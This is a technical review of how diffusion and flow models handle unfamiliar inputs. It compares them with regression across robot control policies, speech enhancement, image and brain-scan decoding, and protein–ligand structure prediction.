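In a related experiment with 10-million-parameter networks on Tool-Hang, the gap similarly fell from 29 points with human demonstrations to 15 with demonstrations from the zero-noise flow policy, averaged over the three architectures. Variation in the human data may therefore account for a good part of flow's advantage. Another possible reason for the remaining gap is that the demonstrator was itself a flow model, so its actions may be easier for a second flow model to imitate.

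### Measuring adherence one step off the path

A robot that makes a small error arrives at a state that no demonstration visited, and it must choose its next action from there. Pan and colleagues created such states by adding a little Gaussian noise to an expert's action and running the result in the simulator. The next state is slightly wrong but physically possible. Adding noise directly to the observation could have produced observations that no robot would ever encounter.

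They then scored the policy's action at the new state with the off-manifold norm, which the first section described in words. The calculation finds the k training states closest to the new one and puts their expert actions into the columns of a matrix A. For a predicted action a, the norm is

min over u of ‖a − A·u‖

The vector u contains one weight per neighbouring action, so A·u can be any weighted sum of those actions. The norm is the distance from a to the nearest such sum.

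On Tool-Hang, with policies trained on the deterministic demonstrations, the norm averaged 0.067 for regression and 0.042 for flow, a 37% reduction. However, these averages come from only 32 states and three architectures, and the paper reports no spread. It is also hard to tell how much a difference of 0.025 affects the robot's movements.

Besides averages, the measure can also fail to penalize actions of the wrong size. The weights in u can take any value, so an action ten times larger than any expert's can still have a norm of zero if it points in the right direction. A vector of zeros always has a norm of zero, so a policy that makes its actions smaller tends to improve its score, whether or not they are more expert-like.

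These conditions are also only slightly unfamiliar. The policy's input is a vector of positions one small error away from a demonstration, and there is no image encoder. The result is relevant to a robot drifting off course, but much less so to a robot given an image unrelated to its training data.

### Flow policies react less to small disturbances

Pan and colleagues used the same nudges to measure how sensitive each policy is to its input. They picked 100 states where the demonstrations were most ambiguous and nudged the robot 64 times at each. The sensitivity score for a state is the largest resulting change in the policy's action, divided by the size of the nudge.

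| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T, simulator state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, simulator state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, simulator state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-Hang, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Flow was less sensitive than regression in every row, which fits its lower off-manifold norm. The difference is clear on Push-T but weak on Tool-Hang, where flow's success rate exceeded regression's by the most. With the convolutional network, for example, the Tool-Hang scores were 1.63 ± 0.79 for regression and 1.53 ± 1.01 for flow.

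The Orange Duck's blog post *Noise, Neural Networks, and Flow-Matching* shows a similar result in a toy example. A flow model and a deterministic predictor both overfitted a handful of data points, but the flow model's curve between those points was much less extreme.

These measurements are evidence against the idea that flow policies succeed because many small steps allow sharper responses to the input. Pan and colleagues also prove a limit on this sharpness. Suppose the correct outputs for a condition form a single peak at least as concentrated as a normal distribution with variance 1/κ. If the ideal velocity field changes by at most L per unit change in the condition, the final output changes by at most L·√(1 + 1/κ) per unit. The square root is about 1.41 for a variance of 1 and about 1.005 for a variance of 0.01, so in the second case even infinitely many steps add almost no sharpness.

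The limit does not apply to the obstacle example, where the outputs form two peaks. It also does not guarantee smooth behaviour at unfamiliar conditions, where training does not determine the velocity field.

### Noise, refinement, or both?

A flow policy differs from a regression policy in three ways. It learns a distribution instead of a single answer, it receives random noise as an input during training, and it refines its output over several steps, each with its own training target. Pan and colleagues tested the noise and the stepwise refinement without the distribution learning.

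Straight flow, the noise-only variant, is the regression policy trained with random noise in place of the usual zero input. It still predicts the action in one step, and the noise contains no information about the action, so the best prediction is still the conditional mean.

The refinement-only variant, residual regression, makes a first estimate and then a second, without any noise. In the paper's main description, the second step trains on an input of 0.9 times the correct action, so a network could learn to divide by 0.9 and never learn to correct a mistake. The appendix gives a different formula, in which the second step receives the network's own first estimate.

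The minimal iterative policy, or MIP, combines noise and refinement. Write f(c, x, s) for the network, where c is the condition, x the current sample and s the time. The training loss is

‖f(c, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖f(c, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

Here a is the expert's action and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term is ordinary regression, and the second trains the network to recover the action from a slightly noisy copy. At run time the policy computes a first estimate â₀ = f(c, 0, 0) and returns f(c, 0.9â₀, 0.9). It uses no random input, so the same observation always gives the same action.

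| Policy | Noise in training | Supervised refinement | Success relative to flow, seven hardest tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | No | No | 0.74 |
| Straight flow | Yes | No | 0.74 |
| Residual regression | No | Yes | 0.73 |
| MIP | Yes | Yes | 1.02 |
| Flow | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |

Neither ingredient helps alone, but together they match flow. The cleanest evidence comes from a single MIP network, tested on Tool-Hang with the convolutional architecture. Using only its first estimate, the network succeeds 50% of the time, close to the 46% for ordinary regression. Adding the second step raises success to 74%.

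A version of MIP that also uses random noise at run time has the same 80% success rate on Tool-Hang as MIP itself, so sampling adds nothing there. Removing the training target for the first step cuts success to 42%.

MIP also had a lower off-manifold norm (0.054) than regression (0.067) and residual regression (0.062). This suggests that supervised refinement with training noise improves adherence to the data manifold, and that sampling from a distribution isn't necessary for this. But MIP reduces the norm only about half as much as flow does and still matches flow's success rate, so the norm cannot fully explain why these policies work.

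The result has exceptions. On an image-based task that involves fitting a square part, MIP with Diffusion Policy's transformer averaged 4% success over its last five checkpoints, while flow averaged 93%. MIP's best checkpoint reached 90%, so training was probably unstable. Adding noise to the observation in the first step, while keeping the action noise in the second, cut success on Tool-Hang from 85% to 8% with one architecture and to zero with the other two. Training on noisy conditions therefore doesn't automatically make a policy robust to unfamiliar ones.

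### How a second step could pull an answer towards the data

Pan and colleagues do not apply MIP to the two-output example, but the calculation is short. With probabilities of 0.7 for −1 and 0.3 for +1, the first step returns −0.4, just as regression does. The second step receives 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36.

In training, this input would have been −0.9 or +0.9 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is about e^65 times more likely if the training output was −1 than if it was +1, so the ideal second step returns almost exactly −1. A deterministic policy can therefore end at a training output if it learns to treat its first estimate as a noisy action.

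However, MIP can't choose between the two outputs when they are equally probable. Its first estimate is 0, the second step receives 0, and by symmetry it returns 0 again. The robot drives into the obstacle, whereas a flow model with random starting noise would go round it.

The calculation also assumes an ideal second step. An input of −0.36 is more than five standard deviations from either −0.9 or +0.9, so a real network would have trained on almost no inputs like it, and its output would depend on how it extrapolates.

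This can't be the main explanation for the robot results if the demonstrations rarely contain conflicting actions. Pan and colleagues write that "no known mechanism accounts for greater manifold adherence" in flow policies than in regression policies. Theory predicts that a generative model learns to project its outputs onto the surface where the training data lie, but a well-trained regression network should learn that too, so the theory doesn't predict a difference.

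One candidate, the preference for small weights that regularisation creates, was tested using two linear regressions in sequence. The regularisation penalty shrank the outputs smoothly in every direction but did not pull them onto the surface or keep them there.

They conjecture that noise prepares the network for its own errors. Without noise, the second step trains only on perfect inputs, so it isn't trained to correct imperfect ones. With noise, it trains on inputs near each correct action, which may include the imperfect actions that the first step produces. This would explain why refinement needs noise, but not why the corrected action ends up closer to the experts' actions than a good regression policy's action does.

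### Why a plausible answer can have a larger error

An output can be more realistic than the conditional mean and still be further from the correct answer on average. Let μ be the mean of the correct outputs for a condition and V their variance. A deterministic predictor that returns f has an expected squared error of

V + ‖f − μ‖²

A diffusion model that draws from a distribution with mean m and variance V̂ has an expected squared error of

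V + V̂ + ‖m − μ‖²

The extra term appears because the model's random choice is independent of which output is correct. If both models are perfect, f and m equal μ and V̂ equals V, so sampling doubles the expected squared error. In the obstacle example with equal probabilities, the deterministic answer of 0 always has a squared error of 1. A diffusion sample has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

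Averaging n samples from the diffusion model reduces the extra error from V̂ to V̂/n, but the average may be as implausible as the regression output. Single samples can have a lower squared error than the regression output only if the diffusion model's mean is closer to μ by enough to offset V̂.

On an unfamiliar condition, both models' means may be wrong. If the means are wrong by the same amount, the diffusion model's samples still have the larger squared error on average, however realistic they look, because they also vary around that mean. A toy experiment by Pan and colleagues shows one kind of error replacing another. They trained small regression and flow networks on 1,024 points of the curve sin(1/x), which oscillates faster as x approaches zero. Neither model could follow the fastest oscillations. The regression model averaged them out, and so did the flow model when its starting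 noise was fixed at zero. With random starting noise, the flow model's outputs scattered instead.

Whether the larger error matters depends on the task. On Tool-Hang with the DiT, flow had a higher validation error than regression (0.080 vs. 0.063) but succeeded more often (76% vs. 20%). Random spread among samples probably explains little of the gap in success, because averaging 64 samples barely changed the flow policies' success. Pan and colleagues suggest that precise tasks tolerate errors in some directions but not others. Squared error counts errors in all directions equally. In a hypothetical example, a tool that approaches a hole slightly too slowly will still go in, but one that is off by the same distance sideways will hit the rim.

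### Speech enhancement in louder noise

Speech enhancement allows a similar comparison. The condition is a noisy recording, and the output is an estimate of the clean speech. Researchers in this field call deterministic predictors "discriminative" or "predictive" models.

Early work on speech enhancement favoured diffusion. *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2022) points out that training data cannot cover every acoustic condition, so a model that learns what clean speech sounds like might cope better with new kinds of noise than one that learns only a direct mapping from noisy to clean speech. *Conditional Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Speech Enhancement* (2022) reported that its diffusion model generalised well to noise absent from training, unlike non-generative methods. *Speech Enhancement with Score-Based Generative Models in the Complex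 STFT Domain* (2022) cited several earlier generative methods with the same advantage. *Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement in Matched and Mismatched Conditions Using a Heun-Based Sampler* (2023) cited several studies in which diffusion outperformed leading deterministic systems under unfamiliar acoustic conditions, including one that trained on one collection of noisy speech and tested on another.

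Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026) got different results in a larger study, *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*. They argue that earlier studies often relied on small datasets with little variety. They built two training sets of about 1,000 hours each. In one, the speech was between 5 decibels quieter and 30 decibels louder than the noise. In the other, it was up to 25 decibels quieter. Testing models trained on the first set with very noisy recordings shows how they handle louder noise than in their training data.

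They also trained one network, NCSN++, as a deterministic predictor, as a diffusion or flow model, and as a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN produces its output in one pass and is trained to make a second network misclassify its outputs as real.

The table covers test recordings in which the speech is 8 to 11 decibels quieter than the noise, so the noise has roughly 6 to 13 times the power. SI-SDR measures, in decibels, how closely the output matches the clean signal. PESQ compares the output with the clean signal to predict how listeners would rate it. Both columns show the improvement over the unprocessed recording.

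| Model | SI-SDR gain: trained on loud noise → on quieter noise | PESQ gain: trained on loud noise → on quieter noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | 15.99 → 14.94 | 0.73 → 0.64 |
| GAN | 16.97 → 16.03 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
| FlowSE (flow matching) | 16.80 → 15.10 | 0.57 → 0.45 |
| GALDSE (diffusion) | 16.75 → 15.22 | 0.46 → 0.37 |
| BBED (diffusion) | 16.74 → 14.66 | 0.56 → 0.39 |
| SGMSE+ (diffusion) | 12.35 → 7.55 | 0.53 → 0.31 |

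When the noise was louder than in training, SI-SDR fell by 1.05 decibels for the deterministic predictor and by between 1.5 and 4.8 decibels for the four diffusion and flow models. FlowSE and GALDSE still scored slightly higher than the predictor on SI-SDR, but all four scored well below it on PESQ. Their PESQ scores were lower even with suitable training data, so the unfamiliar noise level isn't the main reason for that difference.

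The GAN lost the least performance and scored highest in every column, without step-by-step refinement. Robustness in this task therefore doesn't require whatever helps flow policies on Tool-Hang.

Shetu and colleagues also tested quieter noise, but only the recordings in the table above lie entirely outside the training range. The group with speech 0 to 3 decibels quieter than the noise falls inside that range, although they label it as mismatched too. Another deterministic network in their comparison has identical scores for both training sets, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits it.

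Unlike the louder noise in the earlier tests, which hides more of the speech, a new kind of noise may leave the speech just as audible. Unusually, the diffusion models also start sampling from the noisy recording, instead of from pure noise, and move toward the clean speech. An unfamiliar recording therefore changes both the starting point and the denoiser's input.

Both scores measure conditional fidelity, because they compare the output with the correct one. A third score, DNSMOS, estimates how good speech sounds without using the clean recording, so it is closer to a measure of adherence. Shetu and colleagues report it only for familiar noise levels. There, the diffusion models BBED and GALDSE scored 4.11 and 4.15, higher than both the deterministic version of the same network (4.02) and the real clean speech (4.01). The diffusion models matched the clean speech less closely than the deterministic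 network did on PESQ (about 2.8 against 3.04), but slightly more closely on SI-SDR.

*Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement with Joint Generative and Predictive Decoders* (2023) notes that generative and predictive models distort speech in different ways, and makes use of this by combining their outputs in the first and last diffusion steps.

Generative models can also invent speech. Older ones based on variational autoencoders, which compress a recording and reconstruct it, sometimes produced speech-like sounds from recordings that contained only noise. To look for invented speech in newer models, Shetu and colleagues ran the enhanced recordings through an automatic speech recogniser and counted the wrong words. For speech 4 to 7 decibels quieter than the noise, the word error rate fell from 89% in the unprocessed recordings to 43% with BBED and 46% with FlowSE. For speech 0 to 3 decibels quieter,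 both models left the rate unchanged at 39%, although the sounds became much closer to the original speech.

Word errors can also come from missing or blurred speech, so they are only an indirect sign of invention. When the speech was more than 7 decibels quieter than the noise, Shetu and colleagues found sound patterns in the generative models' outputs that were absent from the clean recordings, which is more direct evidence. They suggest that these models depend heavily on the noisy input and invent more when noise almost completely hides the speech. The word-error test did not include the deterministic networks, so it can't show whether diffusion gets more words wrong than regression does.

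## What do diffusion decoders do with unfamiliar image and brain features?

A diffusion decoder is a conditional diffusion model that generates an image from a feature vector. When the features come from a moderately unfamiliar picture, the generated image often looks natural and shares some content with the original. When they come from a brain scan, the image can look just as realistic but get little more than a familiar category right. Part of that error arises before the diffusion model runs, because the model that predicts the features from the scan maps new categories onto familiar ones.

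### Drawing an image from features

*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) presents a decoder for features from networks that learn without labels. In the main set-up, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The decoder receives those numbers through layers much like FiLM and starts each picture from fresh noise.

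Many images have similar features, so different starting noise gives different pictures. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same kind of decoder and treats only what stays the same across samples as information in the features. If every sample shows a dog facing left while the background changes, the features contain the dog and its pose but not the background.

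The rule assumes that the decoder is accurate for these features. A decoder trained only on daylight photographs would generate daylight scenes every time, even if the features came from a night scene. When the features are unfamiliar, a detail that appears in every sample may therefore come from the decoder's training data.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that processing a recording can preserve or lose information about its target but can't add any. A diffusion decoder can turn a vague feature vector into a detailed photograph, but the extra detail is a guess based on other images, so the photograph's sharpness doesn't show how much information the vector contained.

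### A face model that reconstructed a horse

In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) gave a picture of a horse to a model trained only on human faces, and the reconstruction looked close to the original. This appears to be strong evidence that diffusion decoders generalize to unfamiliar images.

However, the decoder received more than the image's features. The encoder summarises an image in 512 numbers, and the decoder uses a deterministic sampler, DDIM. To reconstruct an image, Preechakul and colleagues also run the sampler backwards from the original to find the starting noise that would produce it. For a 128 × 128 colour image, this noise map contains 49,152 numbers, as many as the image itself.

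They measured how much each part contributed, using 30,000 face photographs from a different collection than the training images. SSIM measures structural similarity, and a perfect match scores 1.

| What the decoder receives | SSIM | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features and inferred noise map | 0.991 | 0.00006 |
| Inferred noise map only (an ordinary DDIM model) | 0.917 | 0.002 |
| Features and fresh noise | 0.677 | 0.007 |

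A model given only the noise map reconstructs faces more accurately than the autoencoder given its features and fresh noise.

A one-dimensional example shows why running the sampler backwards works even for images the model cannot generate. Suppose the training outputs are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ideal deterministic sampler multiplies its starting noise by 0.1. Running it backwards turns an output of 5 into a starting value of 50, and running it forwards from 50 gives 5 again. But fresh noise almost never goes beyond 4, so ordinary sampling almost never produces outputs beyond 0.4.

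The horse's noise map was similarly abnormal. It did not look normally distributed, and it contained visible details of the horse. Preechakul and colleagues warn that for such images both the features and the noise map may fall outside the learned distributions, so they can no longer be interpreted or blended sensibly. Decoding the horse's features with fresh noise would test the features more fairly. I guess this would produce a face, but the published reconstruction can't show whether it would.

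### Unfamiliar pictures with fresh noise

Bordes and colleagues did use fresh noise. To check fidelity on familiar images, they computed each generated picture's features and ranked ImageNet's validation images by how closely they matched. The original image almost always ranked first with the self-supervised encoder DINO (mean rank 1.00), but its mean rank was 5.65 with an encoder trained on class labels.

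They then tried pictures unlike ImageNet's photographs, including cells under a microscope, sketches, cartoons and the Earth from space. Judged by eye, the samples shared recognisable features with the originals. The decoder did worse on segmentation masks from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, which use flat colours to mark the road, cars and other objects.

Either network could have caused this failure, because both had trained only on ImageNet. To find out which, Bordes and colleagues kept the encoder and trained a new decoder on Cityscapes masks. The new decoder reproduced the masks very faithfully, so the features must have contained much of the information that the first decoder failed to use. Only the features could have supplied the details of a particular mask, though the new decoder could have filled in a typical street layout from its training data.

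*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) tests an ImageNet-trained decoder on frames from the simulated Push-T task. The reconstructions keep the layout but shift the colours of the block and the agent. The paper attributes this to the gap between synthetic and natural images. The encoder may also have lost the colour information, which training a second decoder on simulator frames would test.

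### Edited, adversarial and noisy features

Experimenters can also change the features directly. When Bordes and colleagues fed the decoder points on the straight line between two images' features, the samples combined characteristics of both images. They also took a picture of a dog wearing clothes and found the feature dimensions that were most often active in similar images. When they set those dimensions to zero, the dog and the background disappeared and the decoder generated a variety of clothes. When they instead replaced those dimensions with values from a picture of an unclothed dog, the decoder generated that dog wearing clothes.

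A decoder that only retrieved training images could not do this reliably, and a search for the nearest training images found no copies among the samples. However, the edits reuse values from real images, so they stay fairly close to real feature vectors and provide less evidence about features far from anything the encoder would produce.

Adversarial images test the encoder more than the decoder. Bordes and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a dog photograph in the direction that most increased a classifier's error. With features from the label-trained encoder, the decoder generated a lion. With two self-supervised encoders, it kept generating dogs until the alteration was visible to a person. The lion probably came from features that had moved into a familiar region belonging to another animal, in which case the error was in the encoder rather than the decoder.

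Some newer systems use a diffusion model to generate features and a separate decoder to turn them into pixels. Generated features are slightly imperfect, so the decoder receives vectors that no real image produced. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains the decoder on noisy features for this reason. With one weak encoder, this improved the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38 but made reconstructions from exact features slightly worse. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) also fine-tunes its decoder with noise to make it less sensitive to small errors. These results apply to diffusion decoders only by analogy, and the added noise only produces features close to familiar ones.

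### Realistic pictures from brain scans

Brain decoding adds another stage, in which a regression model called the translator predicts image features from brain activity. An fMRI scanner records this activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels while a person looks at pictures. A generator then turns the predicted features into a picture.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined two methods that had produced very realistic pictures, StableDiffusionReconstruction (Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen). Both methods make a rough initial image, then refine it with a diffusion model conditioned partly on predicted features from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared feature space.

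Both methods were tested on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has 30,000 brain recordings per person. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the text features of its pictures and found only about 40 clusters, each describable in one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures shared these clusters, and many test pictures closely matched training pictures in both subject and layout.

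They therefore repeated the experiment on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from training. It also includes simple geometric shapes, which appear only in the test set. The two diffusion methods still produced realistic pictures, even turning plain shapes into realistic scenes, but the pictures matched the originals far less well than on NSD. An older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match the predicted ones, gave recognisable reconstructions on both datasets.

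The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 recordings per person, and the diffusion methods may need more data than iCNN. Shirakawa and colleagues analysed one person from each dataset, and their research group developed both iCNN and Deeprecon. Their tests of the separate stages are therefore more informative than the overall comparison.

### New categories collapse onto old ones

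To test the translator alone, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one of the 40 clusters from the NSD training data and predicted features for its pictures. They then checked which cluster's average each prediction most resembled. For many clusters, the translator never identified the missing cluster and its predictions matched other clusters. A control trained on equally many examples from all the clusters did much better.

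The translator is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For a new brain recording, its prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ are the training feature vectors and mᵢ are weights that depend on the recording. The prediction is always a weighted sum of training features, much as self-guidance gives a weighted sum of velocity fields.

Limiting predictions to combinations of the training feature vectors need not restrict them much, because thousands of varied vectors can span the whole feature space. The restriction is tighter when the vectors form a few clusters. With two clusters, most of the variation lies along the line between them, and noise in the brain data hides much of the rest. The regression mainly learns where a recording falls along that line, so even when a new category lies away from the line, its prediction falls near the line. Shirakawa and colleagues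 call this "output dimension collapse".

In their simulations, more examples of the same clusters did not help. Every simulation used 500,000 training examples, but the model never identified a new cluster when the training data had few clusters and succeeded when it had enough. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, and was far smaller than the number needed to fill the whole space.

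Because of this collapse, even when the brain activity is unfamiliar, the features predicted from it may be ordinary. The diffusion model can then generate a typical picture of the wrong category without extrapolating.

A common score can miss the problem. Pairwise identification asks whether a prediction is closer to the correct picture than to another test picture, so chance is 50%. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the prediction contains no information beyond the category. If q is the success rate when the two pictures come from different categories, the expected accuracy is

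(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q

With two categories and q = 1, the score is 75%. With 40 categories it is almost 99%, even though the prediction can't distinguish one giraffe picture from another. In the test with missing clusters, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance while the translator failed to identify the category.

### What the generator gets wrong

Shirakawa and colleagues tested the generator by giving it the true features of each target picture instead of features predicted from brain data. The two diffusion methods produced pictures with similar subjects but different appearances, whereas iCNN came close to the originals. So even predicting the features perfectly from brain data would not have made the diffusion methods reproduce the targets faithfully.

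Inaccurate reconstructions are probably due more to the choice of features than to the denoising. Text features come from captions, which leave out most of a picture's layout, so even a perfect denoiser would have to invent what is missing. When Shirakawa and colleagues decoded Brain-Diffuser's features separately, the ones used for the initial image gave close reconstructions, while the CLIP features gave reconstructions that differed greatly from the original. Bordes and colleagues also obtained faithful samples from self-supervised features, which shows that a diffusion decoder can preserve appearance when its condition contains enough detail.

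The Cityscapes failure was different. There, the features did contain the detail, and a decoder trained on suitable images could recover it.

### Can a convincing picture count as evidence?

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with meaningless brain data, made by shuffling each voxel's values across the test images. Some of the selected pictures still resembled their test images convincingly. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

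Brain-Diffuser did not use this selection. Shirakawa and colleagues note that a later report on StableDiffusionReconstruction used a fairer procedure, showing three pictures chosen at random from five. This change answers the objection about selection but does not reduce the overlap between training and test categories.

The dispute has since extended to imagined pictures. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima that had claimed a major advance. According to Kamitani and Shirakawa, the reanalysis found that the study had selectively reported its best examples and used a circular score. Pictures made from predicted CLIP features reached about 75% in pairwise identification when the comparison also used CLIP features, but their pixels matched the targets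 little better than chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they co-wrote the reanalysis and that it was still under review.

They also explain why realism is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often genuine reconstructions look convincing than spurious ones do. In their illustration, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of only 1.06, so seeing a realistic picture would raise the probability that the reconstruction is genuine from 50% to about 51%. Picking the true image out of 100 candidates is a stronger test. If a genuine reconstruction passes with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, the ratio is 90 and a pass raises the probability from 50% to about 99%. The candidates have to be similar enough that category or brightness alone won't identify the right one.

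*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, predicts that as the brain signal weakens, the output approaches a typical picture of whatever category the translator infers. These pictures would vary less than samples from the marginal distribution, and CLIP scores and realism ratings could both fail to detect this. The review recommends running the pipeline without a meaningful signal as a control. Reporting every picture from that run, not just the best, would give the success rate that the shuffled-scan examples lack.

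## What do they predict for unfamiliar molecules and physical events?

When a diffusion model predicts how a drug binds or how a ball moves, its output for an unfamiliar input often looks plausible but resembles an example from training. Only one of the failures below is clearly linked to diffusion, which is that models predict folded structure in protein regions that have none. Weather models trained without diffusion also make severe storms too weak, and the tests on binding sites and moving balls don't include a matched regression model for comparison.

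### Invented order in disordered proteins

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules attached to them. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a large network, called the trunk, that takes in the protein's sequence, the sequences of related natural proteins and the chemical formulas of any other molecules. A diffusion module then uses the trunk's features to denoise random atom positions into a structure. The trunk therefore serves as the feature encoder.

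AlphaFold 2 placed atoms with a deterministic structure module and needed carefully tuned penalties during training to keep the chemistry realistic. AlphaFold 3 does not use these penalties, because it learns local chemistry by denoising at low noise and the overall arrangement by denoising at high noise. Each sample has sharply defined local structure even when the network is uncertain where part of the molecule belongs.

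This sharpness is a problem in disordered regions, stretches of protein with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts them as long, easily recognised ribbons, but the diffusion module tends to fill them with compact, plausible-looking structure, which Abramson and colleagues call hallucination.

A likely reason is that experiments often cannot resolve disordered regions, so these regions are missing from the training structures. One nuclear pore complex in the paper has 1,854 unresolved residues (the units of a protein chain). Where the data contain no target, the loss does not determine the output, and the module may reproduce local patterns from folded proteins.

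The remedy fits this explanation. Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer v2.3, a deterministic version of AlphaFold 2, to the training data. Disordered regions in these structures are usually long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce loops too. A benchmark of disordered proteins confirmed that this greatly reduced the invented structure. AlphaFold 3 usually gives the invented structure that remains very low confidence scores.

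AlphaFold 3 also has a new trunk and different training data, so comparing it with AlphaFold 2 does not isolate the effect of the diffusion module. But Abramson and colleagues attribute the problem to the switch to a generative model.

Drawing more samples can add little variety. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closed when a certain drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, and ten samples without the drug were all closed. Including the drug in the condition therefore doesn't affect whether the predicted structure is open. For antibodies, rerunning the whole network with up to 1,000 random seeds kept improving the top-ranked prediction, but drawing five diffusion samples per seed instead of one made no significant difference. The useful variation in the antibody predictions seems to come from the trunk rather than from the diffusion module's starting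 noise.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, the small molecule that binds to it: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They altered the proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind in its original place.

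Their main example was the human enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They tried three different ways of replacing the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Replacement for the 11 residues | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
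| None | 0.61 | All four find the binding mode |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All four keep the same binding mode |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold keep ATP fully inside the pocket, and the other two stay biased towards it |
| Residues with dissimilar size and polarity | 0.00 | All four keep ATP in the original site |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the models. In the simulations, ATP still spends 42% of its time in the pocket because it keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone. The other two tests give much clearer evidence. Several of the wrong predictions in those tests were also physically implausible because they contained overlapping atoms.

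CDK2 with ATP was in the training data. Masters and colleagues repeated the tests with an inhibitor bound to another protein, MEK1, in a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three models placed the inhibitor almost correctly in the unaltered protein and left it there after every alteration. RoseTTAFold failed even on the unaltered protein.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes from the CASF-2016 benchmark. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position when the site was intact. After the alterations, between 42% and 52% still put it within that distance. More than half of the correct placements therefore remained after the site was destroyed, and the confidence score did little to predict which ones would.

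Changing the ligand gave more varied results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In their simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group, 0.06 after two and zero after three. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved the sugar out gradually, while Boltz-1 kept it near the original site throughout. Chai-1 displaced it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but according to their simulations it came too early.

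In another test, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the ligand only when its charge reached +3, and the rest stayed bound. The other two models' predictions hardly changed. So the models respond to the chemistry, but too weakly to keep the ligand out of the familiar site.

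Part of the cause may lie upstream of the diffusion module. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and known structures. Changing eleven residues in a long sequence probably won't change the search results, so much of the input to the trunk stays the same. This resembles the brain-decoding failure, in which the translator turned a new category into familiar features before the generator ran.

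Dependence on related sequences may not fully explain why the models keep ATP in the ruined pocket. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on having diverse related sequences but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not, yet those two also kept ATP there. Gradually shifting the diffusion module's input to the trunk's features for the altered protein would show whether the trunk or the diffusion module fails to respond to the change.

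These tests are also flawed because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere, and a ligand that does not bind has no correct position. But the model could place the ligand elsewhere on the surface or give it low confidence, so a confident placement in a ruined pocket is still an error.

### Accuracy falls as complexes become less familiar

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used 2,600 real complexes published after the models' training data ended, rather than artificially ruined binding sites. They scored each complex by its resemblance to the closest training example, multiplying the overlap between the two pockets by the overlap between the two ligands' shapes and chemical features. A complex therefore counts as familiar only if a similar ligand sits in a similar way in a similar pocket.

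The success rates of four co-folding models (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix) rose steadily with similarity to the training data. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand lay within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances to the protein were also accurate. This trend is hard to see in standard tests because 87% of the complexes in the widely used PoseBusters benchmark score above 50 out of 100 for similarity.

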